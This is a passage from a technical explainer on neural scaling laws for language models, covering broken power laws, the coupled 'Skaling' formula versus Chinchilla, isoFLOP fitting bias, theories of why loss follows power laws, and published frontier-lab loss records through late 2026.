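L = E + (K / x^p) × [1 + (x / d)^(1/s)]^(−qs)

Here x is the quantity being scaled, such as data or parameters, and d is the value of x at which the break occurs. When x is far below d, the square bracket is close to 1 and the reducible loss falls as x^(−p). When x is far above d, the bracket is close to (x/d)^(1/s), the two s's cancel, and the reducible loss falls as x^(−(p + q)). The constant s sets how gradual the change is. Each further break adds another bracket and three more constants.

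An ordinary power law can only fall, and on linear axes it falls fastest at the start. A broken power law can rise for a while if q is negative enough, so it can describe double descent, in which larger models do worse over some range before they improve again. It can also describe a task on which models make almost no progress and then improve suddenly.

Caballero and colleagues tested the formula on 20 language measurements, using results from smaller amounts of training data to predict results from larger amounts. It gave the best forecast for 15 of them. But only five of the 20 measured the ordinary loss of language models, and the gain on those was tiny. Of the rest, ten were scores on specific tasks and five were translation losses. The table gives the forecasting errors for the five language models.

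| Parameters | Power law without a floor | Power law with a floor | Broken power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 0.64% | 0.03% | 0.04% |
| 134 million | 1.43% | 0.15% | 0.09% |
| 262 million | 1.55% | 0.09% | 0.08% |
| 453 million | 1.65% | 0.07% | 0.06% |
| 1.07 billion | 1.71% | 0.17% | 0.10% |

Adding a floor cut the error by a factor of 10 or more. Also adding a break reduced it further by at most 0.07% of the loss. At a loss of 3, that is 0.002 nats, a tenth of the random variation between runs that Kaplan and colleagues estimated. The break helped much more for translation, reducing errors from 1.0–5.6% to 0.1–1.7%.

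The formula has three extra constants, for a total of six. Caballero and colleagues also fitted it to GPT-3's scores on various tasks, using seven model sizes to predict the eighth, so they had only one more data point than constants. Seven sizes were enough for some tasks, but for many others the scores were so noisy that the fit would have needed considerably more.

More data points do not help a fit predict the curve beyond a sharp break if they all come before it. Caballero and colleagues trained a small Transformer to add four-digit numbers, averaging over more than 1,000 runs at each dataset size. The break came at about 415 training examples, and they could forecast the rest of the curve only when the fit included runs with at least 720. Even in a noiseless simulation, they needed points up to 415.

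Suppose the exponent of the reducible loss is 0.1 before a sharp break and 0.3 after it, and the experiments stop at a tenth of the break point. A thousandfold extrapolation would predict that half of the reducible loss remains, but only a fifth would. The experiments would show no sign of the break. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that most fitting methods also return a single best curve without an uncertainty range.

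The case for broken power laws is good for task scores but weak for pretraining loss. The formula also has only one variable, so developers cannot use it to decide how to divide compute between parameters and tokens.

### Adding the two terms or coupling them

Because the Chinchilla formula adds its two terms, doubling the training text lowers the loss by the same number of nats for a model with 100 million parameters as for one with 10 billion. In August 2026 Videau and colleagues, at Meta, proposed a formula without this restriction, which they call the Skaling law:

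L = E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^k

When k = 1, the formula is the same as Chinchilla's. When k is below 1, extra data helps a large model more than a small one. For example, if k = 0.4 and more text halves the data term inside the bracket from 1 to 0.5, the loss falls by 0.14 for a small model with a size term of 1 and by 0.20 for a larger model with a size term of 0.25.

Kaplan and colleagues gave almost the same expression before Chinchilla, in a 2020 footnote. Their version had separate exponents for N and D, a free outer power and no floor. They set it aside because it needed one more constant and did not fit their assumption that the penalty for limited data shrinks as 1/D.

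Videau and colleagues first looked for the coupling without assuming any formula. They used neighbouring runs to estimate how the benefit of a larger model changes as the data grows. This change is zero under any formula that adds a function of N to a function of D. Their estimates were nonzero everywhere on the grid, and most had the sign expected for k below 1.

They then fitted both laws to the Farseer data and to SK-Grid, their own set of 134 runs. The Farseer data consists of 404 published runs with 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens. The table gives the average error in the predicted loss.

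| Runs predicted | Farseer, Chinchilla formula | Farseer, Skaling law | SK-Grid, Chinchilla formula | SK-Grid, Skaling law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the fitted range | 0.77% | 0.41% | 0.81% | 0.33% |
| Larger models | 1.48% | 0.47% | 0.83% | 0.39% |
| More data | 1.98% | 0.88% | 1.44% | 0.58% |
| Both, well outside the range | 2.46% | 2.31% | 5.17% | 0.70% |

Flexibility alone does not explain the improvement. A nine-constant formula published with the Farseer data did worse than the Skaling law in nearly all of these tests, although Videau and colleagues acknowledge that it is harder to fit.

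Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) provide a separate check in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*. They trained models with 48 million to 1.7 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens, searched for a good learning rate and batch size for each combination of model size and token count, and left the largest model out of the fit. The typical error on that model was 0.017 nats with the Chinchilla formula and 0.006 nats with the Skaling law. Their k was 0.41, the same as on the Farseer data.

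The choice between the formulas also changes the other constants. On the runs of Ajroldi and colleagues, the loss-compute exponent f is 0.084 under the Skaling law, where f = k × αβ / (α + β), compared with about 0.13 from the exponents of the Chinchilla fit. Letting k vary also lowers the floor, from 1.42 to 1.03 on those runs and from 0.45 almost to zero on the Farseer data. Videau and colleagues do not conclude from this that loss can reach zero. A lower k makes the curve flatten more slowly, a higher floor makes it flatten sooner, and the runs were too small to separate these effects.

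The fitted value of k also varies across datasets. It was between 0.31 and 0.45 on the two main datasets, but 0.77 to 0.90 on Farseer's code runs and about 0.77 on the runs recovered from DeepMind's figure. On DeepMind's runs, the Skaling law was hardly more accurate than the Chinchilla formula, and it was slightly less accurate for larger models. Videau and colleagues suggest that tuning explains part of the difference, since badly chosen learning rates could hide or exaggerate the coupling.

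Barkeshli and colleagues refitted DeepMind's runs, replacing the additive formula with a small neural network that predicted the loss from N and D. This nearly halved the error on runs left out of the fit. When they fitted a separate data exponent for each model size, most of the values lay between 0.3 and 0.6, so a single β is a simplification. But the allocation exponents were similar, at 0.48 with the network and 0.51 with the formula. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, that difference changes the recommended model size by only about a quarter.

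### How far apart the recommended ratios are

For a fixed amount of compute, the N that minimizes the bracket also minimizes its k-th power. The Skaling law's rule for the best allocation therefore has the same form as the Chinchilla formula's, but with different numbers.

Videau and colleagues write that the best token-to-parameter ratios under the Chinchilla formula and the Skaling law differ 100-fold at frontier compute, but their detailed results show a smaller gap. At 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the Chinchilla formula fitted to the Farseer data gives about 380 tokens per parameter, while the Skaling law and two estimates made without a formula give 20 to 40, a 10- to 20-fold difference. That compute is about 5,000 times that of the largest run in the grid. Under their fitted trends, the gap grows by about 40% for every tenfold increase in compute, so it would reach 100-fold only beyond 10³⁰ FLOP.

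The Skaling law's best ratio falls with compute on the Farseer data but rises on SK-Grid, by about 18% for every tenfold increase in compute, and rises faster still on the runs of Ajroldi and colleagues. Coupling the terms changes the recommended amount of data, but does not consistently lower it below what the Chinchilla formula recommends.

A developer who never changes the token ratio can mostly ignore the problem. Videau and colleagues grouped the Farseer runs by ratio and predicted the loss of the eight runs in each group that used the most compute. A plain power law in compute with a floor, fitted to each group separately, had an average error of 0.99%. The Skaling law, fitted once to all the groups, had an average error of 0.60%, and the Chinchilla formula had one of 2.34%. For ratios between 10 and 40, the plain power law was the most accurate.

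### A parabola on a lopsided curve

The isoFLOP method does not require a formula for the whole loss surface, but it fits symmetric parabolas, and an isoFLOP curve is symmetric only if α equals β.

For example, suppose that α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, and that at the best model size the floor is 1.7, the size term 0.1 and the data term 0.2. These values satisfy the condition for the best allocation, because 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25 × 0.2. Suppose also that three models are trained with equal compute: one of the best size, one 16 times smaller and one 16 times larger. The smaller model gets 16 times as many tokens as the best-sized one, and the larger model gets a sixteenth as many. Since 16^0.5 = 4 and 16^0.25 = 2, the loss is 1.7 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 2.0 at the best size, 1.7 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 2.2 for the smaller model and 1.7 + 0.025 + 0.4 = 2.125 for the larger one.

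| Model size | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 of the best | 0.400 | 0.100 | 2.200 |
| Best | 0.100 | 0.200 | 2.000 |
| 16 times the best | 0.025 | 0.400 | 2.125 |

Put the three models at −1, 0 and 1 on the horizontal axis, where one step means a factor of 16. The parabola through them has its lowest point at

(2.200 − 2.125) / (2 × (2.200 − 2 × 2.000 + 2.125)) = 0.075 / 0.65 = 0.115

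The estimated best size is therefore 16^0.115, or 1.38, times the true one. This 38% error occurs even though the example has no noise and the grid is centred perfectly. The error is 20% if the sizes range over a factor of 8 in each direction, 8% for a factor of 4, and 2% for a factor of 2.

The error persists at larger compute budgets because the size term and the data term at the optimum shrink by the same factor, which cancels in the fraction above. Every estimated best size is therefore off by 38%. The method gets the allocation exponent right but the coefficient wrong, as Czech and colleagues showed in general. For the rounded 2022 Chinchilla exponents and a factor of 16 in each direction, they found that it recommends about 5% too few tokens.

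Nobody knows the best model size in advance, so the grid is usually off centre. In simulations by Czech and colleagues, this caused larger errors when the grid was narrow. If the grid is off by the same factor at every compute budget, again only the coefficient is wrong. If it drifts further off as compute grows, the exponent is wrong too, and the error increases the further the fit is extrapolated. Czech and colleagues saw signs of such drift in the published curves for Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek.

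To estimate the cost, they read the Llama 3 losses off Meta's graph and fitted them with both parabolas and the Chinchilla formula. At Meta's budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the optimum from the parabolas had about 60% more tokens and 38% fewer parameters than the optimum from the formula. If the formula is right, following the parabolas would waste 6.5% of the compute, or about $1.4 million, with a 90% interval of $0.4 million to $2.9 million.

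Lopsidedness explains little of that 6.5%, because α and β were almost equal for Llama 3. When Czech and colleagues simulated the Llama 3 experiment with a narrow, drifting grid, the waste was only 0.2%. In the real data, nearly all of the 6.5% disappeared once they removed off-centre points and budgets where the curve was too flat to have a clear minimum. The exponents can differ much more in models trained on several kinds of data. In simulations based on two such models, the waste was 8% for the one trained on audio and text and 10% for the one trained on images and text.

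Their replacement fits the Chinchilla formula directly, but with an easier search. Once α and β are fixed, the formula is linear in E, A and B, so standard least squares finds the best values of those three exactly. The program searches only over α and β, trying a grid of 1,024 pairs and refining the best one. This also avoids the directions in which a search over all five constants makes hardly any visible progress, which caused DeepMind's 2022 search to stop early.

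Czech and colleagues compared the methods on thousands of noisy artificial datasets with a strongly lopsided curve and a drifting grid. The worst error in the allocation exponent was 716% with parabolas, 44% with DeepMind's type of search and 34% with the new one. The two searches had about the same typical errors. Even with equal exponents and perfect centring, the parabolas' estimates had about eight times the variance.

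All these tests used artificial losses generated by the Chinchilla formula, and Czech and colleagues state that they assume the formula is correct. That assumption fails on the Farseer data, where fitting the formula directly gives 380 tokens per parameter. An isoFLOP parabola would be less affected by this error, because coupling changes the height of the curve but not where its lowest point falls. Switching from parabolas to the additive formula can therefore make a small bias much larger.

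Sometimes fitting the old formula better reduces error more than adopting a new one. Videau and colleagues fitted the differences in loss between pairs of runs, which cancels out the floor, and then estimated the floor. For the most distant Farseer runs, this cut the Chinchilla formula's error from 2.46% to 0.79%, well below the Skaling law's 2.31%. On SK-Grid, it cut the error only from 5.17% to 3.67%, and the Skaling law was still much more accurate.

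### Which disagreements would change a training run

If the Skaling law describes the Farseer data correctly, a developer who trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the Chinchilla formula's token ratio could reach the same loss with 35% to 50% less compute by using the best ratio. This estimate uses the Skaling law's fitted exponents.

Fitting errors usually waste less compute, because the bottom of an isoFLOP curve is so flat. In the worked example, a model 38% too large has a loss only 0.002 nats above the minimum and wastes about 4% of its compute. The 6.5% waste for Llama 3 is similar. Waste of this size is worth avoiding when a run costs tens of millions of dollars, but nobody could detect it in the finished model's loss. The error from DeepMind's early-stopped search was more serious, wasting an estimated 11% of compute at Gopher's budget and more at larger budgets.

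For pretraining loss, a break in the power law has so far made no practical difference within the range of the experiments. Small runs cannot rule out a break at larger scales, which would matter most to someone deciding whether to pay for a much larger run at all.

The dispute over coupling is easier to test. If the fitted trends for the Farseer data hold, the Skaling and Chinchilla laws already give optimal ratios that differ by a factor of three to six at 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, the top of the existing grid. According to the Skaling law, using the Chinchilla ratio at that budget would raise the loss by 0.8% to 2%. Training a pair of models at that budget, one with each ratio, and repeating this a few times should be enough to show which ratio is better for that data and training recipe.

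## 2020 to 2026: explanations of the power law and predictions of its exponents

The studies described so far took the power law as given and estimated its constants. A theory of why loss follows a power law could predict which constants should stay the same. Most theories attribute the power law to the training text, so the exponents can change when the text changes. Since 2025, a group at MIT has argued that the power law comes from the way language models are built and trained. If so, the exponents should be the same for a wide range of texts, and only the coefficients should vary.

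### Skills learned in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that predicting text takes a long list of separate skills and facts, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. A model either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used skills first. The share of predictions that need the k-th most common skill follows a power law:

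p_k ∝ 1 / k^(1 + α)

If every skill lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it is needed, the reducible loss of a model with the first n skills comes from all the skills it still lacks:

L − E ∝ (sum of 1 / k^(1 + α) over all k > n) ≈ 1 / (α × n^α)

If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the reducible loss falls as N^(−α). For data, suppose that a model has to see a skill used a certain number of times before it learns it. The rarest skill it can learn from D tokens is then the one for which D × p_n equals that number. So n grows as D^(1/(1 + α)), and

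L − E ∝ D^(−α/(1 + α))

On this theory, the data exponent is always smaller than the size exponent. The 2022 Chinchilla constants roughly agreed with the theory, since a size exponent of 0.339 implies a data exponent of 0.253 and DeepMind's fit gave 0.285. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues did not agree with the theory. Its size exponent of 0.348 implies a data exponent of 0.258, but the fitted value was 0.366, about five standard errors higher.

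Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. Small networks learned each subtask abruptly, but their average loss across all subtasks fell smoothly as a power law. The theory predicted the exponents only roughly. For training steps, it predicted 0.29, while the measured exponent was 0.45.

Real text has no list of skills to count, so the researchers took 10,000 tokens that a small Pythia model predicted well and grouped together those that would change the model's parameters in similar ways. They treated each group as one skill. Larger Pythia models had a size exponent α of 0.083, so the group sizes should have fallen with a slope of −1.08. The measured slope was about −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. That range allows any α from 0.04 to 0.44, which covers most of the size exponents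 that researchers have reported for language. Predictions of most tokens also improved gradually as models grew, which the theory can explain only by assuming that each of these tokens depends on many skills.

### The geometry of the data

An older theory does without separate skills. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, treat each input as a point in a space with d independent directions. The model divides this space into about N regions and approximates the correct answer by a flat surface in each. The width of a region is then proportional to N^(−1/d). The error of a flat approximation grows as the square of the width, and the loss grows as the square of the error, so

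L − E ∝ N^(−4/d)

The theory explains why a power law can hold over such a wide range of model sizes. If d is 53, halving the width of the regions takes 2⁵³ (about 9 × 10¹⁵) times as many parameters, so a model can grow by many orders of magnitude before the regions become much narrower.

Sharma and Kaplan set d themselves in experiments where small networks learned to imitate other networks, and the exponents were close to 4/d. For language, the 2020 size exponent of 0.076 implies a d of about 53, while direct measurements inside a GPT-type model gave at least 90. This mismatch doesn't contradict the theory, which allows exponents above 4/d when the data have a simple structure, but the theory did not predict the language exponent.

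Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the argument to data and found that some exponents should depend on the dataset and others should not. When a fixed model has far more data than it needs, the remaining effect of limited data comes from random variation in the sample and shrinks as 1/D for any dataset. Kaplan and colleagues' joint formula had used the same 1/D rule. When the model is very large and performance is limited by the amount of data, the exponent depends on the geometry of the data.

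Bahri and colleagues derived this exactly for linear models. If the variance of the data in its i-th most important direction falls as 1/i^(1 + α), the loss falls with the same exponent, α, in both model size and data. The two exponents are also nearly equal in the Chinchilla refit. In experiments on images, switching datasets or adding noise changed the exponents a lot, but merging the categories the network had to recognise did not.

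### An exponent predicted from the text

None of these theories had predicted a language model's exponent from the text alone. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, did so for training on limited data. They used two measurements of the text:

- γ describes how quickly the next token becomes less uncertain as a reader sees more of the preceding text. With n preceding tokens, the uncertainty above its final level falls as n^(−γ).
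- β_c describes how quickly the statistical connection between two tokens fades with distance. For tokens n places apart, it falls as n^(−β_c). The paper writes this as β, which here already stands for the Chinchilla formula's data exponent.

A connection estimated from D tokens has a random error of about 1/√D. A model can learn to use a token n places back only if the connection is stronger than this error, so the longest usable distance grows as D^(1/(2β_c)). If the model quickly learns to make good use of everything within that distance, its loss is limited by the uncertainty that remains there:

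L − E ∝ (D^(1/(2β_c)))^(−γ) = D^(−γ/(2β_c))

The researchers tested this on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText-103. They made the models large enough and trained them long enough that only the amount of text limited the loss. The predicted ranges below span one standard error on either side of the estimate, and the measured ranges are 95% intervals.

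| | TinyStories | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| β_c | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted data exponent | 0.172 to 0.198 | 0.116 to 0.166 |
| Measured, five smallest datasets | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured, all datasets in the fit | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

On TinyStories, ten times as much text multiplies the usable distance by 3.7 and lowers the loss by about 35%. Models with a context of 64 tokens or more followed the same trend until they reached their context limit. The theory also predicts how much text a model needs before it benefits from a context of a given length. The loss curves for different context lengths nearly coincided after rescaling by γ and β_c.

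This is the most specific success of any of the theories, because no constant was adjusted to match the learning curves. But the prediction still depends partly on trained models. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of their best-trained models, because counting cannot give the uncertainty after long contexts. For WikiText, the central estimate used only three points. The usable distance never exceeded a few tens of tokens, whereas current models process far longer texts.

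Cagnetta and colleagues expect many deep networks trained on the same text to share an exponent and differ only in their coefficients. A different text would have a different γ and β_c, and so a different exponent.

### Power laws without power laws in the data

Barkeshli and colleagues asked whether the data need to contain a power law. They randomly linked about 50,000 pairs among 8,192 points, generated sequences by random walks along the links, and trained a two-layer Transformer to predict the next point. All the points have similar numbers of links, and the correlation between two steps fades exponentially as they get farther apart, so the sequences contain no power law.

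The loss still followed a power law. The researchers compared a power law with an exponential curve, each with a floor, on datasets increasingly similar to real text. One dataset reproduced only how often each token follows another in web text. They generated two others with small Transformers. The last two columns of the table show how many times larger the average squared error was for the exponential than for the power law.

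| Training data | Size exponent | Data exponent | Exponential's error, size | Exponential's error, data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks on a random graph | 1.03 | 0.75 | 7× | 24× |
| Pairs of neighbouring tokens | 0.98 | 0.55 | 56× | 390× |
| Text from a one-layer Transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 | 22× | 60× |
| Text from a two-layer Transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 | 11× | 24× |
| Web text | 0.50 | 0.41 | 15× | 15× |

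An exponential is a weak alternative, so the comparison does not rule out other curves that flatten slowly. But by this measure the power law fits the random walks about as well as it fits web text, which is hard to explain if the power law in the loss always comes from the data. The geometric theory doesn't obviously explain the fit either, because the points are separate symbols with no smooth space between them.

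In these experiments, the law kept the same form when the data changed completely, but its exponents changed. The size exponent halved between pairs of tokens and web text, although the network design and vocabulary stayed the same.

Training choices also affected the size exponent. It was 0.35 instead of 0.50 for another set of two-layer models, trained on the same web text but with longer inputs, larger batches and a different rule for setting the initial parameters and learning rates. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that small models often perform poorly because they are hard to train, rather than because they cannot represent the answer. Perfect tuning at every size might therefore remove the power law in model size.

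They also warn that leaving out the floor can cut an exponent by more than half, which affects the tests of the earlier theories. Michaud and colleagues had fitted the Pythia losses without a floor. Adding one moves the expected slope for skills from −1.08 to about −1.16, closer to the measured −1.24. The geometric theory's formula describes the reducible loss, so the appropriate exponent is closer to the Chinchilla refit's 0.348. That implies a d of about 11 instead of 53, which is further from the measured value of at least 90.

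Cagnetta and colleagues fitted straight lines on logarithmic axes to both the uncertainties and the learning curves, so neither fit allows for a floor. The two slopes still match, but 0.185 and 0.141 are not directly comparable with Chinchilla's data exponent of 0.366.

### Three mechanisms for fixed exponents

Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that today's language models all have the same exponents, and that changes in data or design affect only the coefficients. They call this universality, a term from physics, where very different systems can share the same exponents near a phase transition. They base their argument on separate mechanisms for training time, width and depth.

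The mechanism for training time involves softmax, the function that turns a model's scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. To give one token nearly all the probability, the model needs large gaps between its scores, so training has to keep increasing their spread, *s*. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, calculated how fast this happens. Once *s* is large, most predictions are nearly settled, and the remaining loss comes mainly from cases where the two leading tokens have almost equal scores. The share of such cases is proportional to 1/s, and so is the reducible loss. Training increases *s* in proportion to the slope of the loss, which is proportional to 1/s²:

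ds/dτ ∝ 1/s², so s ∝ τ^(1/3) and L − E ∝ τ^(−1/3)

Here τ is training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates of all updates. Halving the reducible loss takes eight times as much training. The exponent does not depend on how often different words or skills occur, but the result holds only in a middle stage of training, when *s* is large but still far below its final value. If training uses each token once, τ is roughly proportional to D, and the data exponent is also one third.

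The first version of this theory placed the bottleneck in the model's final layer. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026) found that any softmax in a network can cause the same slowdown. Transformers also use softmax in their attention layers, to weight earlier tokens. In Pythia models, the spread of scores in some attention layers grew late in training with an exponent close to one third, while the spread in the final layer did not. Both versions of the theory predict the same exponent, so a loss that falls as τ^(−1/3) cannot by itself show which part of the network is responsible.

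The mechanism for width relies on superposition, in which a model represents many more features than its width *m*, the length of the lists of numbers it works with. The features therefore share directions and interfere with one another. For random directions, the average squared overlap is 1/m, and the loss from interference should fall at the same rate. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) demonstrates this in a toy model, but only when superposition is strong. When it is weak, the loss comes from features that the model leaves out, and the exponent depends on how often they occur, much as in the theory of Michaud and colleagues. Measurements of published language models gave a width exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, concludes that these measurements support one interpretation of the final layer but do not identify what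 causes the scaling in the rest of the network.

For depth, Liu and Gore cite evidence that most layers make similar small corrections instead of each doing a separate step of a long calculation. If the errors of ℓ layers are independent, the squared error of their average falls as 1/ℓ. The loss would instead fall as 1/ℓ³ if the layers were successive steps of one smooth process.

Adding the three contributions gives

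L = E + c_D / D^(1/3) + c_m / m + c_ℓ / ℓ

where the c's are coefficients. A Transformer has about 12m²ℓ parameters. For a given N, the loss is lowest when width and depth grow together, so each grows as N^(1/3), and the formula becomes

L = E + c_N / N^(1/3) + c_D / D^(1/3)

This is the Chinchilla formula with both exponents equal to one third. It gives an allocation exponent of 0.5 and a loss-compute exponent of 1/6, close to the refit's 0.513 and 0.178. The best ratio of tokens to parameters is constant at (c_D / c_N)³. A 26% increase in c_D therefore doubles this ratio, so the coefficients would matter a great deal to developers even if the exponents never changed.

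### How well the fixed exponents fit

Liu and Gore fixed the exponents at their predicted values for most of their fits, then let the exponents vary as a check. They used the Pythia models, the runs recovered from DeepMind's figure and the Farseer runs.

| Runs | Quantity | Predicted exponent | Exponent when free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, four models | Training time | 0.33 | 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Chinchilla | Data | 0.33 | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
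| Chinchilla | Width | 1 | 0.87 ± 0.06 |
| Chinchilla | Depth | 1 | 0.97 ± 0.20 |
| Farseer | Data | 0.33 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |
| Farseer | Parameters | 0.33 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |

The results for training time and data are impressive for a theory that derives its exponent without using the losses. The support for width and depth is weaker. Chinchilla's width exponent is two standard errors below the prediction, and Farseer's size exponent is three below. For Pythia, Liu and Gore estimated the width and depth coefficients and the floor from only six models, and they acknowledge that this part is less conclusive.

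The fits also exclude the 10 Chinchilla runs with the fewest tokens and the 80 Farseer runs with the highest losses, a fifth of the total, because the theory applies only to well-trained models. The researchers chose these numbers to minimize the errors of the fitted constants. Excluding runs can change a fit a lot, as the five outliers in the Chinchilla refit showed. A better method, based on the theory, would be to measure the spread of scores in each run and decide which runs to include before looking at the losses. The theory's toy model enters the one-third stage when this spread passes √(2 ln n), where n is the number of possible tokens, or about 4.7 for a vocabulary of 50,000.

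The fitted coefficients are less certain than their small errors suggest. Liu and Gore fitted the same Chinchilla runs twice, once with separate terms for width and depth and once with a single term for size. The first fit gives a best ratio of 36 tokens per parameter, and the second gives 24. The Farseer runs give 21, and the Pythia runs give 60 ± 38.

Other datasets fit the theory less well. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found size and data exponents that were all between 0.42 and 0.55, and the chess models had a data exponent of 0.68. Most of these models were small and might not have reached the stage that the theory describes. But if any different exponent can be explained by too little training, the theory becomes very hard to refute.

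### Observations that would separate the two views

Liu and Gore suggest that both kinds of theory could be right at different stages of training. In their account, a model early in training spreads its probability over many tokens, softmax behaves almost linearly, and the exponents depend on the data. Later the probabilities become concentrated and the one-third law applies. As evidence, they contrast the exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 predicted from text statistics with the 0.28 and 0.37 from Chinchilla. Much of that difference could come from not subtracting the irreducible loss. Without that subtraction, a true exponent of one third would look like 0.185 on logarithmic axes where the reducible loss was 56% of the total, and like 0.141 where it was 42%.

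The two theories also differ on what limits training. Cagnetta and colleagues held the amount of text fixed and trained the models until more training stopped helping. Liu and Gore describe models that see each token once and could still improve with more updates, and conclude that pretraining is limited more by the number of updates than by the amount of text. The two theories therefore lead to different expectations for several experiments.

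| Experiment | If the data set the exponents | If general mechanisms fix them |
|---|---|---|
| Same training method, texts with different γ and β_c | Data exponents differ as γ/(2β_c) predicts | Data exponents all near one third |
| More passes through the same text | Gains end when the text has no more detectable patterns | Loss keeps falling with τ if the text is varied enough |
| Wider models of the same depth | Exponent depends on how often skills or features occur | Reducible part due to width falls as 1/m |

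Results on repeated text from Muennighoff and colleagues and from Chai and Xiong partly support each view. The first few passes help almost as much as new text, as expected if updates were the main limit. Later passes add little or do harm, so the amount of unique text also becomes a limit.

Changing the network is a poor way to choose between the two views, because both groups expect most new designs to change only the coefficients on a given text. Experiments that reported steeper curves from better training methods are therefore hard for both groups to explain.

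Changing the training text is a better test. TinyStories and WikiText have different predicted exponents, but neither is large enough for a long run without repetition. Researchers could measure γ and β_c on much larger collections, choose two with clearly different predicted exponents, and train the same models on both until the spread of scores shows that they have reached the later stage. They would also need to fit a separate floor for each collection.

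## 2023 to December 2026: loss records from frontier laboratories

Laboratories rarely share the losses of their largest models. OpenAI described one such result in 2023 and published a longer record in November 2026, and Anthropic published its own record in December 2026. The 2023 result tests the power law because OpenAI predicted the loss from the compute used. The two later records plot loss against date, so they are much harder to connect to any scaling law.

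### The forecast of GPT-4's loss

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's final loss on code from its own codebase, which was not in the training data. The researchers fitted a power law plus a constant, L = E + K / C^f in the notation used here, to the losses of smaller models trained with the same methods. None of these models used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They made the prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using any of its partial results, and the final loss was very close to it.

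A correct prediction made in advance is stronger evidence than a good fit. Researchers can improve a fit after seeing the results by adjusting the constants, changing the formula or dropping runs that don't match, but they can't do this for a loss that nobody has measured yet. For example, the two toy laws with floors of 1.7 and 1.5 fitted the same small runs almost equally well. At 10,000 times the compute of the largest run, they predict losses of 1.83 and 1.74, so a single run at that scale would show which law was closer.

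The GPT-4 result therefore supports a power law with a floor, for one training recipe, over four orders of magnitude beyond the fitted data. It provides little information about the constants because OpenAI did not publish them or GPT-4's size and compute. OpenAI also announced the forecast only after it had succeeded, and outsiders cannot tell how many earlier forecasts had failed.

### OpenAI's record since GPT-3.5

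On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models, meaning models that have finished pretraining but not reinforcement learning. It tested them on the same held-out code from its own codebase. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the figures help competitors judge the company's position, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this concern.

The table lists the main values from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column shows each loss converted to perplexity.

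| Model | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics | About 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

These losses are low because code is easy to predict.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the record for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They fitted two connected straight lines to loss against release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes the newest model, which OpenAI has not released.

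The ratio of seven is less certain than its decimal places imply, because the fit has four constants (a starting level, two slopes and the date of the break) and at most 13 points, and the steep line covers less than a year. METR now puts the ratio between four and ten, depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

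The slow line also averages over an uneven path. At 0.022 a year, the loss would fall by roughly 0.08 between 2022 and the break, but it had already fallen by about that much from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little. The loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The record therefore looks more like an early drop, a long flat stretch and a second drop than a slow decline that sped up.

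### Why fixed constants predict a slowdown

If the constants in a scaling law stay the same and compute grows at a steady rate, a chart of loss against date should flatten. Suppose compute grows by a factor g every year. After t years it is g^t times its starting value, and the power law with a floor becomes

L − E = R × g^(−f × t)

where R is the reducible loss at the start. The speed at which the loss falls, in nats per year, is

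speed = f × ln g × (L − E)

The exponent and the growth rate of compute are constant while the reducible loss shrinks, so the loss falls more slowly each year. With an exponent of 0.15 and compute that triples every year, a reducible loss of 0.40 nats falls by 0.061 nats in the first year, 0.052 in the second and 0.044 in the third. The decline would also slow without a loss floor, because the total loss would then shrink by a fixed percentage each year, which amounts to fewer nats as the loss gets smaller.

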